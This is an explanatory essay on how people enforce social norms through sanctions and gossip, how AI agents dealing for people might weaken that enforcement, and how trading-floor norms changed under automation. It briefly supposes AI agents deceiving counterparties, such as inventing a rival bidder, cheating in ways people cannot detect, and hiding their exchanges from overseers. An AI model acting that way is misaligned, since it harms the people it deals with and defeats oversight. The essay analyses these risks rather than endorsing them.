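# The erosion of human social norms when AI agents dominate markets and social life

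## How do people keep norms without courts or police?

Social norms are a group's informal rules, such as returning a favour, keeping your word to a supplier or waiting your turn. People keep them without legislation or police, largely because other people notice a breach, talk about it and treat the offender worse afterwards. Economists, philosophers and anthropologists have studied this kind of enforcement for decades, in villages, among merchants, on trading floors and in the laboratory. It has lately become a practical matter too, because AI agents (systems, usually built on a language model, that plan and act with little step-by-step supervision) have begun to buy, sell, write and negotiate on people's behalf. Whether norms can hold when one or both sides of a dealing are software depends on how people enforce them on one another.

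### Two expectations

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know about and prefer to follow, provided they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation that enough other people think one ought to follow it. For some people, these two beliefs are enough. Others comply only if they also believe they might be punished for breaking the rule or rewarded for following it.

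The proviso separates a norm from a habit. People brush their teeth whether or not their neighbours do. In *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of the later book *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri gives the example of umbrellas. Everybody uses one in the rain and knows that everybody else does, but that knowledge doesn't affect their choice. A convention does depend on what others do, since drivers keep to the right because other drivers do. But hardly anyone is tempted to cheat on a convention of that sort. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on September 3, 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because no driver wanted to stay on the left while expecting everyone else to be on the right.

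Following a social norm usually means giving something up, which Bicchieri illustrates with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing, so a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated last. That person does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. The game now resembles choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the best choice depends on what each player expects the other to do. If the same person stops expecting cooperation, they go back to defecting, even though their character hasn't changed.

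Whether people follow a norm also depends on whose conduct and opinions they have in mind. Bicchieri calls these people the reference network, and it can be narrow. According to Bicchieri, residents of Brazilian favelas punish theft within the group but not theft from outsiders.

### From a breach to a sanction

A sanction is any penalty for breaking a norm, from a frown to exclusion from trade. Suppose a wholesaler starts filling flour sacks a little short. For bakers to sanction the wholesaler, one of them has to weigh a sack, notice the shortfall, and know which wholesaler filled it. That baker then has to tell others, and enough of them have to buy elsewhere or at least make the wholesaler's life unpleasant. If any of these steps fails, the wholesaler keeps the extra flour and the customers. Bicchieri makes the related point that where people can hide a breach, those who comply only for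 fear of sanctions will gradually stop following the norm while still endorsing it in public.

The last link looks like the weakest, because most of the people who hear about the short sacks lost nothing by them. Sanctions from people the breach did not harm are called third-party enforcement, and *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) tested whether people will pay to impose them. Sixty-six students in Zurich played a three-person game, once each and anonymously, for real money. A started with 100 points, B with none and C with 50. A could give B up to 50 points, in multiples of ten. C, who neither gained nor lost by A's choice, could then spend points on punishment, and each point spent took three away from A. At each transfer below an even split, roughly 60% of the 22 Cs chose to punish, although a purely selfish C would never spend a point. The average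 punishment rose as the transfer shrank, and an A who gave nothing lost 42 points on average.

That still left A with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 from sharing equally. In a further experiment with 92 students, Fehr and Fischbacher compared punishment by bystanders and by victims. For every 10 points that A held back below the even split, victims took away about 13.6 and bystanders about 6.2, so A lost by holding back when the victim could punish but still gained when only a single bystander could. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that bystander punishment could have been weak because the design had only one third party. On these figures, two bystanders punishing at the same rate would have taken away more than A gained.

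Third parties also considered whether the other player had defected. When Fehr and Fischbacher had people play a prisoner's dilemma in front of an observer, 46% of observers punished a player who defected on a cooperator, but only 21% punished defection when both players had defected, and those who did punished lightly.

In all these games the observer saw exactly what A had done, at no cost and without error. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to pass that information on, and *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) added that step. The 216 participants came to a computer laboratory in nine sessions of 24. In each round, groups of four received 10 points apiece and decided how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. Each point contributed returned only half a point to the giver, so the selfish choice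 was to keep everything. Nobody met the same partner twice within a game, so a victim could not retaliate later.

Each person played three versions of the game, with six rounds in each. With no communication, the average contribution over the six rounds was 17.54 points out of 60. When players could send a note about one of their partners to the people that partner would play with next, the average rose to 29.79. When the people receiving the notes could also vote to exclude someone for a round, it reached 42.89, even though players were excluded, and so contributed nothing, in 15% of the rounds. Players used more than four-fifths of their chances to gossip, and they wrote mostly about players who had given less than their group's average.

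The two gossip versions differed more in their trends over time than in their averages. With gossip alone, contributions fell from round to round, though more slowly than with no gossip. They rose when players could also act on what they heard by refusing a partner. People who had been shut out contributed about as much as everyone else after they returned.

### Why anyone bothers to punish

When a bystander spends points on punishment, other people benefit from the good behaviour that results. A bystander who cares only about money would therefore do better to let others punish. This is called second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from the order that others' sanctions maintain without ever spending anything to sanction someone oneself. If everyone does this, nobody punishes cheating and people start to cheat.

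Why people punish those who break norms is still an open question. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives three possible explanations. Humans may simply have a taste for punishing wrongdoers, which would fit the Zurich results. Punishing may itself be a norm, so that people who let an offender off face disapproval themselves. Or people may punish to signal that they still support the existing order and so help keep it from collapsing. The last two explanations require only that agents look ahead, not that they have any special human psychology, and this difference will matter for any system that lacks human anger.

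People can keep norms without courts or police partly because the most common sanctions require little sacrifice from those who impose them. In Feinberg's game, three people who each contributed all 10 of their points received 15 points each from the fund, whether a complete free-rider was still in the group or had been voted out. The payout stayed the same because the experimenters doubled the fund for four players but multiplied it by 1.5 for three. People can even benefit from refusing to deal with a known cheat, because it protects them from being cheated.

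*Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared the two sanctions in an online experiment with 265 participants. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, some could pay to deduct points from others, some could do both and some neither. Over four rounds, the option to gossip raised average earnings from 55.9 points to 64.3, while the option to punish lowered them from 65.0 to 55.2 and did not raise cooperation overall. Gossip's effect on cooperation was modest and of borderline statistical significance. The comparison also favoured gossip because it was free, while punishers paid one point to take away three. Still, Wu and colleagues point to evidence that people outside the laboratory seldom punish one another when they lose something by doing so. If that is right, people probably keep norms mostly through talk and avoidance.

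People also sanction each other more when they share social ties. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes research by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty on school committees in rural western Kenya. From the minutes of committee meetings, they found that committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who had fallen behind with school fees, and less often suggested that the village chief visit them. Schools in those areas had less money and worse facilities. Miguel and Gugerty argue that people can shame and pressure those with whom they share friends and obligations, but have little influence over anyone else.

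### When cheating does not pay

The chain from breach to sanction fits into one inequality. Let g be what a person gains by cheating once. Let p be the chance that someone notices the breach, attributes it to the right person and passes the news on. Let L be the value of the future business that the cheat then loses. Someone who cares only about money, and who weighs a risk by its average cost, has no reason to cheat as long as

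g ≤ p × L.

To put a figure on L, suppose that honest dealing is worth v in each period, and that a dollar next period is worth d dollars now. The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1. It covers impatience, and it can also cover the chance that the dealings would have ended anyway. Losing the business from the next period onwards costs vd + vd² + vd³ and so on, which adds up to

L = vd / (1 − d).

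Suppose a trader's reputation brings in $100 a week and d = 0.95. The reputation is then worth 100 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $1,900. If half of all breaches are discovered and become known to the people who matter (p = 0.5), the trader has no reason to cheat for a gain of $950 or less, but does have a reason to cheat for a one-off gain of $1,200.

Since p is the chance that three separate things all happen, it can be low even when each is likely. If a breach has an 80% chance of being noticed, a noticed breach has an 80% chance of being traced to the right person, and a correct accusation has an 80% chance of spreading, p is about 0.51. L depends on how willing others are to sanction. If only half of the trader's customers would leave, L is $950 and the largest gain that the threat deters falls to $475.

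The formula extends a standard result on repeated games. As Wolitzky sets it out, cheating leaves a person no better off if the one-off gain is at most d/(1 − d) times the value lost in each later period. That version assumes everyone sees every breach, so p equals 1. Wolitzky calls this a strong assumption even in a small group and an extreme one in a large group. The inequality also describes only people who weigh gains against losses. Many of Bicchieri's norm-followers would turn down the $1,200 if they believed others in their position would too.

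### A whole community as enforcer

For the trader to lose $1,900, people other than the victim have to react. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), the classic analysis, considers people who keep changing partners, so a victim may never get the chance to retaliate. It shows that cooperation can survive if cheating one partner brings sanctions from others.

One of Kandori's results shows that people can sustain cooperation even when each knows only his or her own experience. Each person cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects on everybody. If one person cheats, the victim defects on the next partner, that partner defects on others, and eventually someone defects on the original cheater. A person who foresees this and is patient enough never cheats in the first place.

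Wolitzky explains why a large market probably could not rely on a threat to punish the whole community for one defection. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky added one realistic detail, a small chance that any given person is a habitual cheat who defects no matter what. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then fall to nearly what they would be if everyone defected, because the threat is useless when somebody is always defecting. Cooperation still fails if people can recognise one another but each pair meets too rarely. With a thousand people pairing off at random, two particular people meet about once in a thousand periods, while someone with d = 0.95 gives little weight to anything beyond the next few dozen. Each encounter reveals one fact about one person, so people learn who the cheats are too late to deter them.

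Gossip restores cooperation both in theory and in laboratory experiments. If partners can tell each other what they think of everyone else before they deal, the information exchanged at each meeting grows with the population, and Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions. Kandori also shows that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels by a systematic rule. A large group needs some way to pass information about particular people to those who will deal with them next.

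### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

News of what someone did does little to enforce a norm if the listeners disagree about whether it was wrong. If half of the trader's customers regard a hidden fee as theft and the other half regard it as ordinary business, only the first half will leave. The threat of losing customers shrinks, just as it did when half of them would not make the effort to leave.

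The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this problem in 2012, and the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute restates their model. They start from punishment, whereas most theories of norms start from compliance. They ask how ordinary, self-interested people come to punish at all, and to punish the same things. If a group solves that, compliance follows, because people avoid what they can predict others will punish. The solution in the model is a classification institution, a body or settled practice that labels conduct as punishable or not. People then punish according to the shared label rather than their own opinions. There must be only one set of labels within the institution's domain, since two rival lists of wrongs would split the punishers.

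In a small group, the institution that decides what is acceptable may be nothing more than group discussion. Anthropologists describe forager bands that work this way, using mockery and criticism both to judge conduct and to punish it. As a society grows, its members' activities and backgrounds become more varied, and discussion leaves some questions unanswered and others in dispute. This creates what Hadfield calls a demand for law, meaning a demand for an identifiable person or body that can settle doubtful cases. In the model, scattered enforcers can coordinate punishment on that body's rulings only if the rulings are, among other things, clear, general, stable and neutral. Legal philosophers prize the same qualities as parts of the rule of law.

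One body can classify behavior as acceptable or unacceptable and leave enforcement to others. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield gives the example of ancient Athens, where courts issued rulings and citizens carried them out. The Athenians built curved meeting places where people could see one another's faces, so each knew the others had heard the same decision. Hadfield argues that most human societies worked roughly this way until police and prisons took over part of the enforcement in the last few centuries.

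Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a norm by the pattern of approval and disapproval that sustains it, and they note that sanctions can sustain harmful behaviour as firmly as helpful behaviour. A norm can also persist after most people have stopped supporting it. Bicchieri describes communities in which many women dislike wearing a veil but each believes that the others expect it of her. They all wear it, and each may take the others' veils as evidence that they believe in the practice, though few of them do.

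## Why might norms weaken when AI agents do the dealing?

Suppose each baker in the flour example now has an AI agent order the flour, and the wholesaler who underfills sacks has another agent sell it. The baker becomes the agent's principal, the person it acts for, and sees little more than a delivery and a bill. Somebody still has to notice the short weight, trace it and spread the news, but the people who used to do this while trading no longer deal with each other directly.

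Those who argue that agents will erode norms start from that absence. If cheating becomes safer, people who comply only because they fear sanctions will stop complying. Bicchieri's norm-followers may also stop once they learn or suspect that others have. The damage could then spread to dealings that involve no agents.

### How much agents already do

In late 2026 people still did almost all of their own buying. AI agents placed $20 million in orders through the payment processor Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (Landymore, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, 2026). Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts their share of orders at about one in 6,150. Larger agent orders may explain part of the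 gap. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count from the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, gives an average of $218 for an agent's order and $98 for a direct purchase.

Growth has been very fast, though. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the long weekend as in the 2025 peak season, but the earlier number was tiny. In the last full week of November, 53% of agent orders came from one product, Meta's assistant Muse, introduced only in September. Shoppers are more willing to take advice from AI than to let it buy for them. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

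These figures all concern buying, and comparable ones are hard to find for negotiating or for the posts and messages that agents write for people. Agents account for only one order in several thousand, so they can hardly have changed how shoppers and shops treat one another. The argument for erosion is therefore mostly a forecast about what happens if agents' share keeps growing.

### Noticing and tracing

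Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents to negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which applications reach a shortlist, mostly in exchanges that no person sees. People will see the outcome, which can look ordinary even when an agent has behaved badly. A seller's agent might invent a rival bidder to get a buyer's agent to pay $20 more, and the buyer would see only a plausible price. A log may record the exchange, but someone would have to read it and know what to look for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, add that agents might find ways to cheat that people cannot detect.

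A buyer who notices a wrong still needs to know whom to blame. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity emerged with the growth of trade and cities, when people began dealing with strangers. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people. In Athens, only registered citizens could go to court to enforce a contract. Firms now register with a state so that others can sue them, but there is no such register for AI agents.

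A shop may not know that its customer is an agent. In the week of November 23, 80% of the agent orders in Forter's network went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. That was up from 15% in early September, when most agents used channels built for them. Forter can evidently identify these orders, but many merchants have less information. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes retailers who cannot link an agent's visit to a sale.

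A cheat can also abandon an identity, since even a person banned from a platform that requires a login can open more accounts. One party can run many false identities, called sybils, to look like a crowd. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues warn in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on agents as market participants, that sybils become harder to detect when agents do the dealing.

### Blame and shame

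If the buyer traces the invented bidder to a company's agent, the company can reply, perhaps truthfully, that nobody told the agent to lie. Hadfield and Koh explain that the law offers limited help here because few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Principals are also usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave an agent or appeared to give it, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves the limits of that authority vague.

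Other customers face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to leave. Some will blame the company, some the developer of the model, and some will call it a glitch. Because they disagree about who is at fault, only some of them would leave, as with the hidden fee.

Shame can keep a person from padding a bill even when nobody would find out. As far as anyone knows, a language-model agent feels no shame. Frowns and cold replies won't deter it unless they reach the person or company it acts for.

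Agents won't necessarily cheat. Developers can train a model to refuse to lie, and a company's agent might be more honest than its sales staff. Hadfield and Koh are cautious about relying on this, because developers specify goals imperfectly and cannot be sure what a trained system is pursuing. They also note that people fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms, whereas developers typically train agents toward narrow targets, such as the number of customers served. An agent's honesty then depends on its developer's training choices, over which other traders in its market have little influence.

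### Copies with the same blind spot

Having more agents check for cheating helps only if they don't all miss the same things. Suppose ten bakers' agents each have a 20% chance of spotting an underweight sack of flour. If they succeed or fail independently, at least one will spot it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all ten are copies of one model and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%.

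Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms across the economy run copies of the same agent, its mistakes no longer cancel out. Baronchelli similarly argues that millions of nominally independent market participants can behave like a handful if they think alike. A cheat who finds a trick that works on one agent can therefore probably use it on all of them. A developer who learns of the trick can also fix every copy at once, but someone has to report it first.

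### The deterrent in dollars

These changes affect the condition for honest dealing, g ≤ p × L, which requires that the gain from cheating not exceed the chance of exposure times the business then lost. When p was 0.5, the threat of losing a $1,900 reputation deterred gains of up to $950. Suppose that agents do the dealing, and that people notice only 20% of breaches, trace 20% of those to the right party, and tell others about half of the breaches they trace. Then p is 0.02, and the threat deters only gains of up to $38. To deter a gain of $950 again, the reputation would have to be worth $47,500, which at the same discount factor means bringing in $2,500 a week instead of $100. The three probabilities are invented for illustration, and real ones could be much higher or lower.

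Disposable identities do a different kind of damage. Let c be the cost of a new identity, including whatever it takes to fake or rebuild the old standing. A cheat who faces a loss larger than c will pay c and start again, so the condition becomes

g ≤ p × min(L, c).

If a fresh start costs $40, a trader caught cheating loses at most $40, however valuable the old reputation was. With a 50% chance of being caught, the threat of that loss deters cheating only when the gain is $20 or less. Perfect detection would raise that limit only to $40, so better monitoring achieves little when a fresh start is cheap.

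### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, let AI agents bargain for real people over real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. A separate Claude agent then represented each person for a week in a marketplace on the office messaging system, posting listings, haggling and closing deals without consulting anyone. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later brought in the goods and swapped them.

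Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run determined the actual exchange. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know about this difference until the end.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku as both buyer and seller. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

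Participants hardly noticed any of this. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

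Baronchelli's explanation is that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. That will usually be true outside an experiment, but it doesn't quite fit this one. Anthropic showed participants all four sets of results before they ranked them, and they still showed no clear preference. Perhaps they cared less about a few dollars an item than about which items they got. A group of 28 is also too small to rule out that some people noticed the difference.

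The bargaining style participants asked for made little difference either. One wanted an agent that colleagues would see as nice and not as a haggler, while another wanted to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices.

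Nobody in Project Deal broke a norm, since getting a good price is not cheating. The finding matters because many norms of fair dealing depend on the wronged party to complain. Victims punished harder than bystanders in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, but they could see what they had lost, as could the players who gossiped in Feinberg's game. The owner of a bike that sold for $38 sees only that price, not the extra $27 it could have brought. If the buyer's agent had obtained that $27 by lying, the owner would have been no more likely to object, because the price could be the same whether the owner's agent was deceived or just bargained poorly.

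People who do suspect something may have nowhere to complain. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* observes that the industry has concentrated on letting agents pay, and that a payment system is incomplete without a way to settle disputes. Project Deal was also a gentle setting, because volunteers were trading with colleagues they would meet again. Anthropic expects agents to face different incentives when they deal with corporations.

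### Rules without authors

Anthropic designed its market and could have stopped it at any time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies*, written mostly at Google DeepMind, that on the present course a vast economy of linked agent markets is likely to emerge without anyone planning it. They call such an economy a "sandbox economy" and expect it to be highly permeable, meaning that events inside it would easily affect the human economy outside.

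Permeability matters for norms because people would live with whatever practices the agents settled into. No single company or country can control it, since it depends on everyone's choices. Tomašev and colleagues also expect unequal agents to widen gaps between people, much as in Project Deal, and to widen them more if agents negotiate constantly and too fast for people to oversee.

Baronchelli worries about who can be held to account for such practices. He borrows his terms from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which an actor who makes an agreement with someone's authority binds that person, called the author. Each bargain an agent makes has an author in this sense, but nobody authorised the going prices and standard terms that emerge when thousands of agents deal with one another. Baronchelli cites a simulated market in which simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive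 price without communicating. In such a market, customers who would boycott a cartel have no agreement to point to and no obvious conspirator to avoid.

Markets have always relied on identity, records and courts, which people built for people. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents will need digital counterparts to these institutions. If they are right, enforcement is weak because this infrastructure is missing, and people could in principle build it.

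### Cheaper checks and firmer promises

The same technology could make norms easier to enforce. Shahidi and colleagues build on the economist Ronald Coase, who used transaction costs to explain much about firms and markets. These costs are the effort of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps them. Agents can do much of this work very cheaply. A baker weighs a sack now and then, but an agent connected to a scale could weigh every one, compare the results with other buyers' and read every review of the wholesaler. It could also pursue a $3 overcharge that no person would spend an afternoon on. If p rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the trader with the $1,900 reputation would have no reason to cheat for $1,710 or less.

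Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends the idea to disputes that people now leave to bans and political fights, such as those over a neighbour's leaf blower. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at a British government funding agency, proposes agreements that people could not otherwise make. Someone who shows a lender their financial history today has to trust the lender to delete it afterwards, and would probably never discover a breach. ARIA wants agents to exchange cryptographic proof of the deletion. This would raise p from almost zero to almost one for a kind of breach that gossip never exposed.

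Agents might even keep promises with no reputation at stake. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by Moshe Tennenholtz about programs that can read one another's code. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both do, the programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even if they play only once and nobody is watching. This works only if each side can be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run.

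Much of this is still a plan. ARIA concedes that the cryptography is not yet practical for many uses and that secure hardware, the available substitute, gives weaker guarantees. It also lists, as one of agents' special abilities, hiding the true nature of their exchanges from overseers, which would help a cheat as much as anyone. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare, and they leave open the overall effect on welfare.

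Even with better tools, an agent can check only what someone has managed to specify, such as the weight of a sack or the deletion of a file. Norms also cover what nobody wrote down, like warning a regular customer that next month's flour will be poor. Contracts that are easy to make could keep trade honest on the specified terms while people lost practice in following the unwritten norms.

### Reasons to expect delay

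In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a reply to Hadfield and Koh, Bryan (2025) doubts that agents will spread as fast as their abilities allow. The user has to explain the task and make sure the agent really attempts it. The agent must then succeed when other agents respond to it, and get information from people who may prefer to withhold it. Finally, partners, customers and regulators have to permit what it does. Bryan considers the later hurdles the hardest because they depend more on institutions than on software. If agents can draft a 20,000-page contract, for example, it is unclear who will sign it and whether that person should be liable for terms nobody could read.

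Bryan compares the situation to a farmer's in 1885. The farmer could easily imagine electric light and the motor car on a farm, but the larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps. Those needed new implements, trained mechanics, bigger farms and a power grid, and many of the benefits had still not arrived thirty years later.

Retailers have already put up some of the barriers Bryan describes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents from its site. But Bryan's argument concerns organisations, and a shopper can adopt an agent without reorganising anything. Muse uses a store's ordinary pages, so it needs no arrangement with the store unless the store blocks it. Consumer buying could therefore change well before corporate purchasing does.

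Delay would give people time to build the missing registers and courts, but it would not necessarily protect the norms themselves. Bryan counts reputations, habits of communication and relational contracts, which are informal agreements that hold because both sides value the future relationship, among the fixtures that slow adoption. He advises firms to loosen such fixtures so that agents can be useful sooner, but people now use some of them to keep one another honest.

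## What happened to trading-floor norms when algorithms took over?

Financial exchanges have already gone through this kind of change. Until the mid-1990s, almost every trade in US shares needed people, usually on the telephone or on a crowded trading floor. By 2018, about half of all purchases and sales came from high-frequency trading algorithms, programs that trade for a firm's own profit within tiny fractions of a second, according to *Material Signals* (MacKenzie, 2018). These programs do a much narrower job than an AI agent that shops or negotiates. But this is the best-documented case of software replacing people who enforced norms on one another, because sociologists studied the trading floors while people still ran them, and some returned to study what replaced them.

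### A trader's word

Traders at Chicago's two big futures exchanges, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (the "Merc") and the Chicago Board of Trade, worked in pits, stepped rings where hundreds of them stood within sight and earshot of one another. They traded futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell a set quantity of something at an agreed price on a later date. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), a history based mainly on interviews with 33 people who experienced the change, describes how two traders made a deal. One shouted or signalled, palm inward to buy and palm outward to sell, and the other accepted by voice or eye contact. A single contract often represented assets worth $250,000 or more, and at that moment the deal depended on the two traders' word.

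After two traders made a deal, each wrote it down separately, and their clerks compared the records. MacKenzie, in *Humming the Wedding March*, an essay on the anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom's study of the pits, reports that clerks at the Board of Trade in the late 1990s typically found a mismatch in as many as 5 to 10 percent of cases. A trader who saw the price turn a few seconds after a deal could therefore deny having made it, and the denial would look like an honest mistake. Yet such cheating was very rare. Traders settled real mix-ups quickly by splitting the difference, and they stopped dealing with anyone who took advantage.

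The pits met the condition g ≤ p × L unusually well. The same people stood in the same places for years and knew one another by nickname, so a trader whose mix-ups were always profitable would presumably stand out eventually. L was the trader's income for the rest of a career. The others could also freeze a trader out while losing almost nothing themselves. The exchange's rules required a broker to deal with the first trader whose shout or signal the broker noticed, but nobody could prove that a broker had noticed.

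Some floor norms required more than honouring a deal. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of how the New York Stock Exchange automated, draws on two earlier ethnographies that recorded such norms. In one, Wayne Baker (1984) found that market makers, the traders who keep a market going by offering both to buy and to sell, had a norm against selling while prices were falling and froze out colleagues who broke it. Selling early in a fall is legal and prudent for one trader, but if all the market makers do it, they deepen the fall they are supposed to cushion. As with Bicchieri's norms, holding back made sense only for a trader who expected the others to hold back too.

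On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock had a single market maker, called a specialist, who also ran its auctions. Specialists could see customers' orders before other people did and had no rivals in their stocks, so they were strongly tempted to exploit customers. Mitchel Abolafia (1996) found that the exchange had built up formal controls. It required specialists to keep trading fair and orderly and not to trade ahead of their customers, and it rewarded those who complied by assigning them new stocks. Abolafia also found a culture of "rule veneration", in which people on the floor constantly cited the rulebook.

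When Beunza and Millo visited in 2003, a specialist they call Ryan described losing money on twelve orders in a row and making some on the last, with every customer getting the same price. A floor governor, an official appointed by the exchange, told Ryan it was a good trade. The exchange also decided who got the next valuable listing, which presumably gave such praise more weight.

### Who the floor protected

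Some brokers pooled their fees in broker groups, and other traders strongly suspected them of steering profitable orders to fellow members. MacKenzie describes these groups as particularly prone to become cartels. Customers were not in the pit, so one who got a slightly worse price as a result could hardly have known, just as the owner of the $38 bike in Project Deal could hardly have known about the missing $27. The people close enough to see it depended on those same brokers for business.

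Building a criminal case required outsiders. In the late 1980s the FBI placed four undercover agents on the floors, two at each exchange, and they secretly recorded what people told them. The operation led to the indictment of 45 traders and a clerk in August 1989.

Traders could also punish people who tried to reform the floor. Leo Melamed, who had led the Merc into financial futures, joined a campaign in 1996 to limit how much members of a broker group could trade with one another. He began to receive death threats, and the Merc took them seriously enough to provide an off-duty policeman as a bodyguard. In an ethnography of floor traders, the management scholar Danielle Warren found that they ostracised colleagues who obeyed the exchange's rules. These traders largely agreed on what to punish, but their norms conflicted with the official rules.

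New York's record was no better. According to Abolafia, specialists in the 1920s helped manipulate the stocks they were responsible for. In October 2003 the exchange fined five of its seven specialist firms $150 million for "habitual abuse" of their position, and the firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle with it. The accusations included trading ahead of clients, known as front-running, and freezing the computer display that matched small orders. Specialists told Beunza and Millo that they froze the display only to hold prices still while they finished an auction. In a separate case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, a judge later reversed the conviction of leading specialists. So the dispute was partly over what counted as a breach. But if even part of the exchange's finding was right, people on the floor had tolerated a great deal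 of front-running while constantly quoting the rulebook.

Getting onto the floor depended heavily on whom you knew. A beginner needed a backer, and traders often backed the sons and nephews of other traders. Zaloom's *Out of the Pits* describes Perkins Silver, a trading firm whose founders had learned their trade in the Chicago pits. Its managers nevertheless saw the pits as destructive cliques that shut out potentially good traders who lacked contacts or were of the wrong sex or ethnic group. The managers were recruiting such people at the time, so they had reason to stress this exclusion, but it follows from how the pits worked. If traders deal only with people they know and trust, even an honest stranger has trouble getting started.

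### Two ways to build a market without a floor

By the end of the 1980s both Chicago exchanges were planning electronic systems, at first only for the hours when the pits were closed. The Board of Trade announced Aurora in March 1989, with Apple as one of its partners. Aurora was to show a simulated pit with an icon for each trader. A user would click on an icon to choose whom to trade with, and nobody's icon could be in two pits at once. The Merc's system, Globex, built with the news company Reuters, showed only a list of prices and quantities, without names. If several people had made the same offer, the matching algorithm filled the one that had arrived first.

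The Merc's side knew that Globex would stop brokers from choosing whom they traded with. MacKenzie quotes an interview in which the Board's people "wanted to pick their brother-in-law", with first come, first served as the natural way to prevent that. Melamed was fighting the broker groups and did not want to give them an electronic pit. But Globex also removed brokers' power to refuse to trade with a cheat, which Aurora would have kept along with the power to favour a relative.

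The Board of Trade dropped Aurora because the global data links of the time could not carry its graphics, and MacKenzie thinks most pit traders might well have preferred a system like it.

Globex could work without ostracism partly because some of the old offences were no longer possible. A computer that matches two orders records both sides at once, so nobody can deny the deal later. Futures exchanges also had clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller and hold deposits from each in case one fails to pay. Since futures are standard contracts, no seller can supply a bad one. An AI agent that orders flour from a stranger for a baker has none of these protections unless somebody builds them.

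Baker's norm against selling while prices are falling had no such replacement. An anonymous list of prices doesn't show who is selling, so other traders can't freeze out someone who breaks the norm.

Few exchanges seem to have weighed this loss as knowingly as Melamed's side did. Pardo-Guerra (2019) spent years looking for a coherent political project behind the automation of British and American stock markets, but found a mass of separate projects, many of them by engineers and middle-ranking staff. *Markets in Milliseconds* concludes that automation "just sort of happened". On that account, the floor's norms mostly disappeared as a side effect of changes that people made for other reasons.

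### Pit etiquette turned into code

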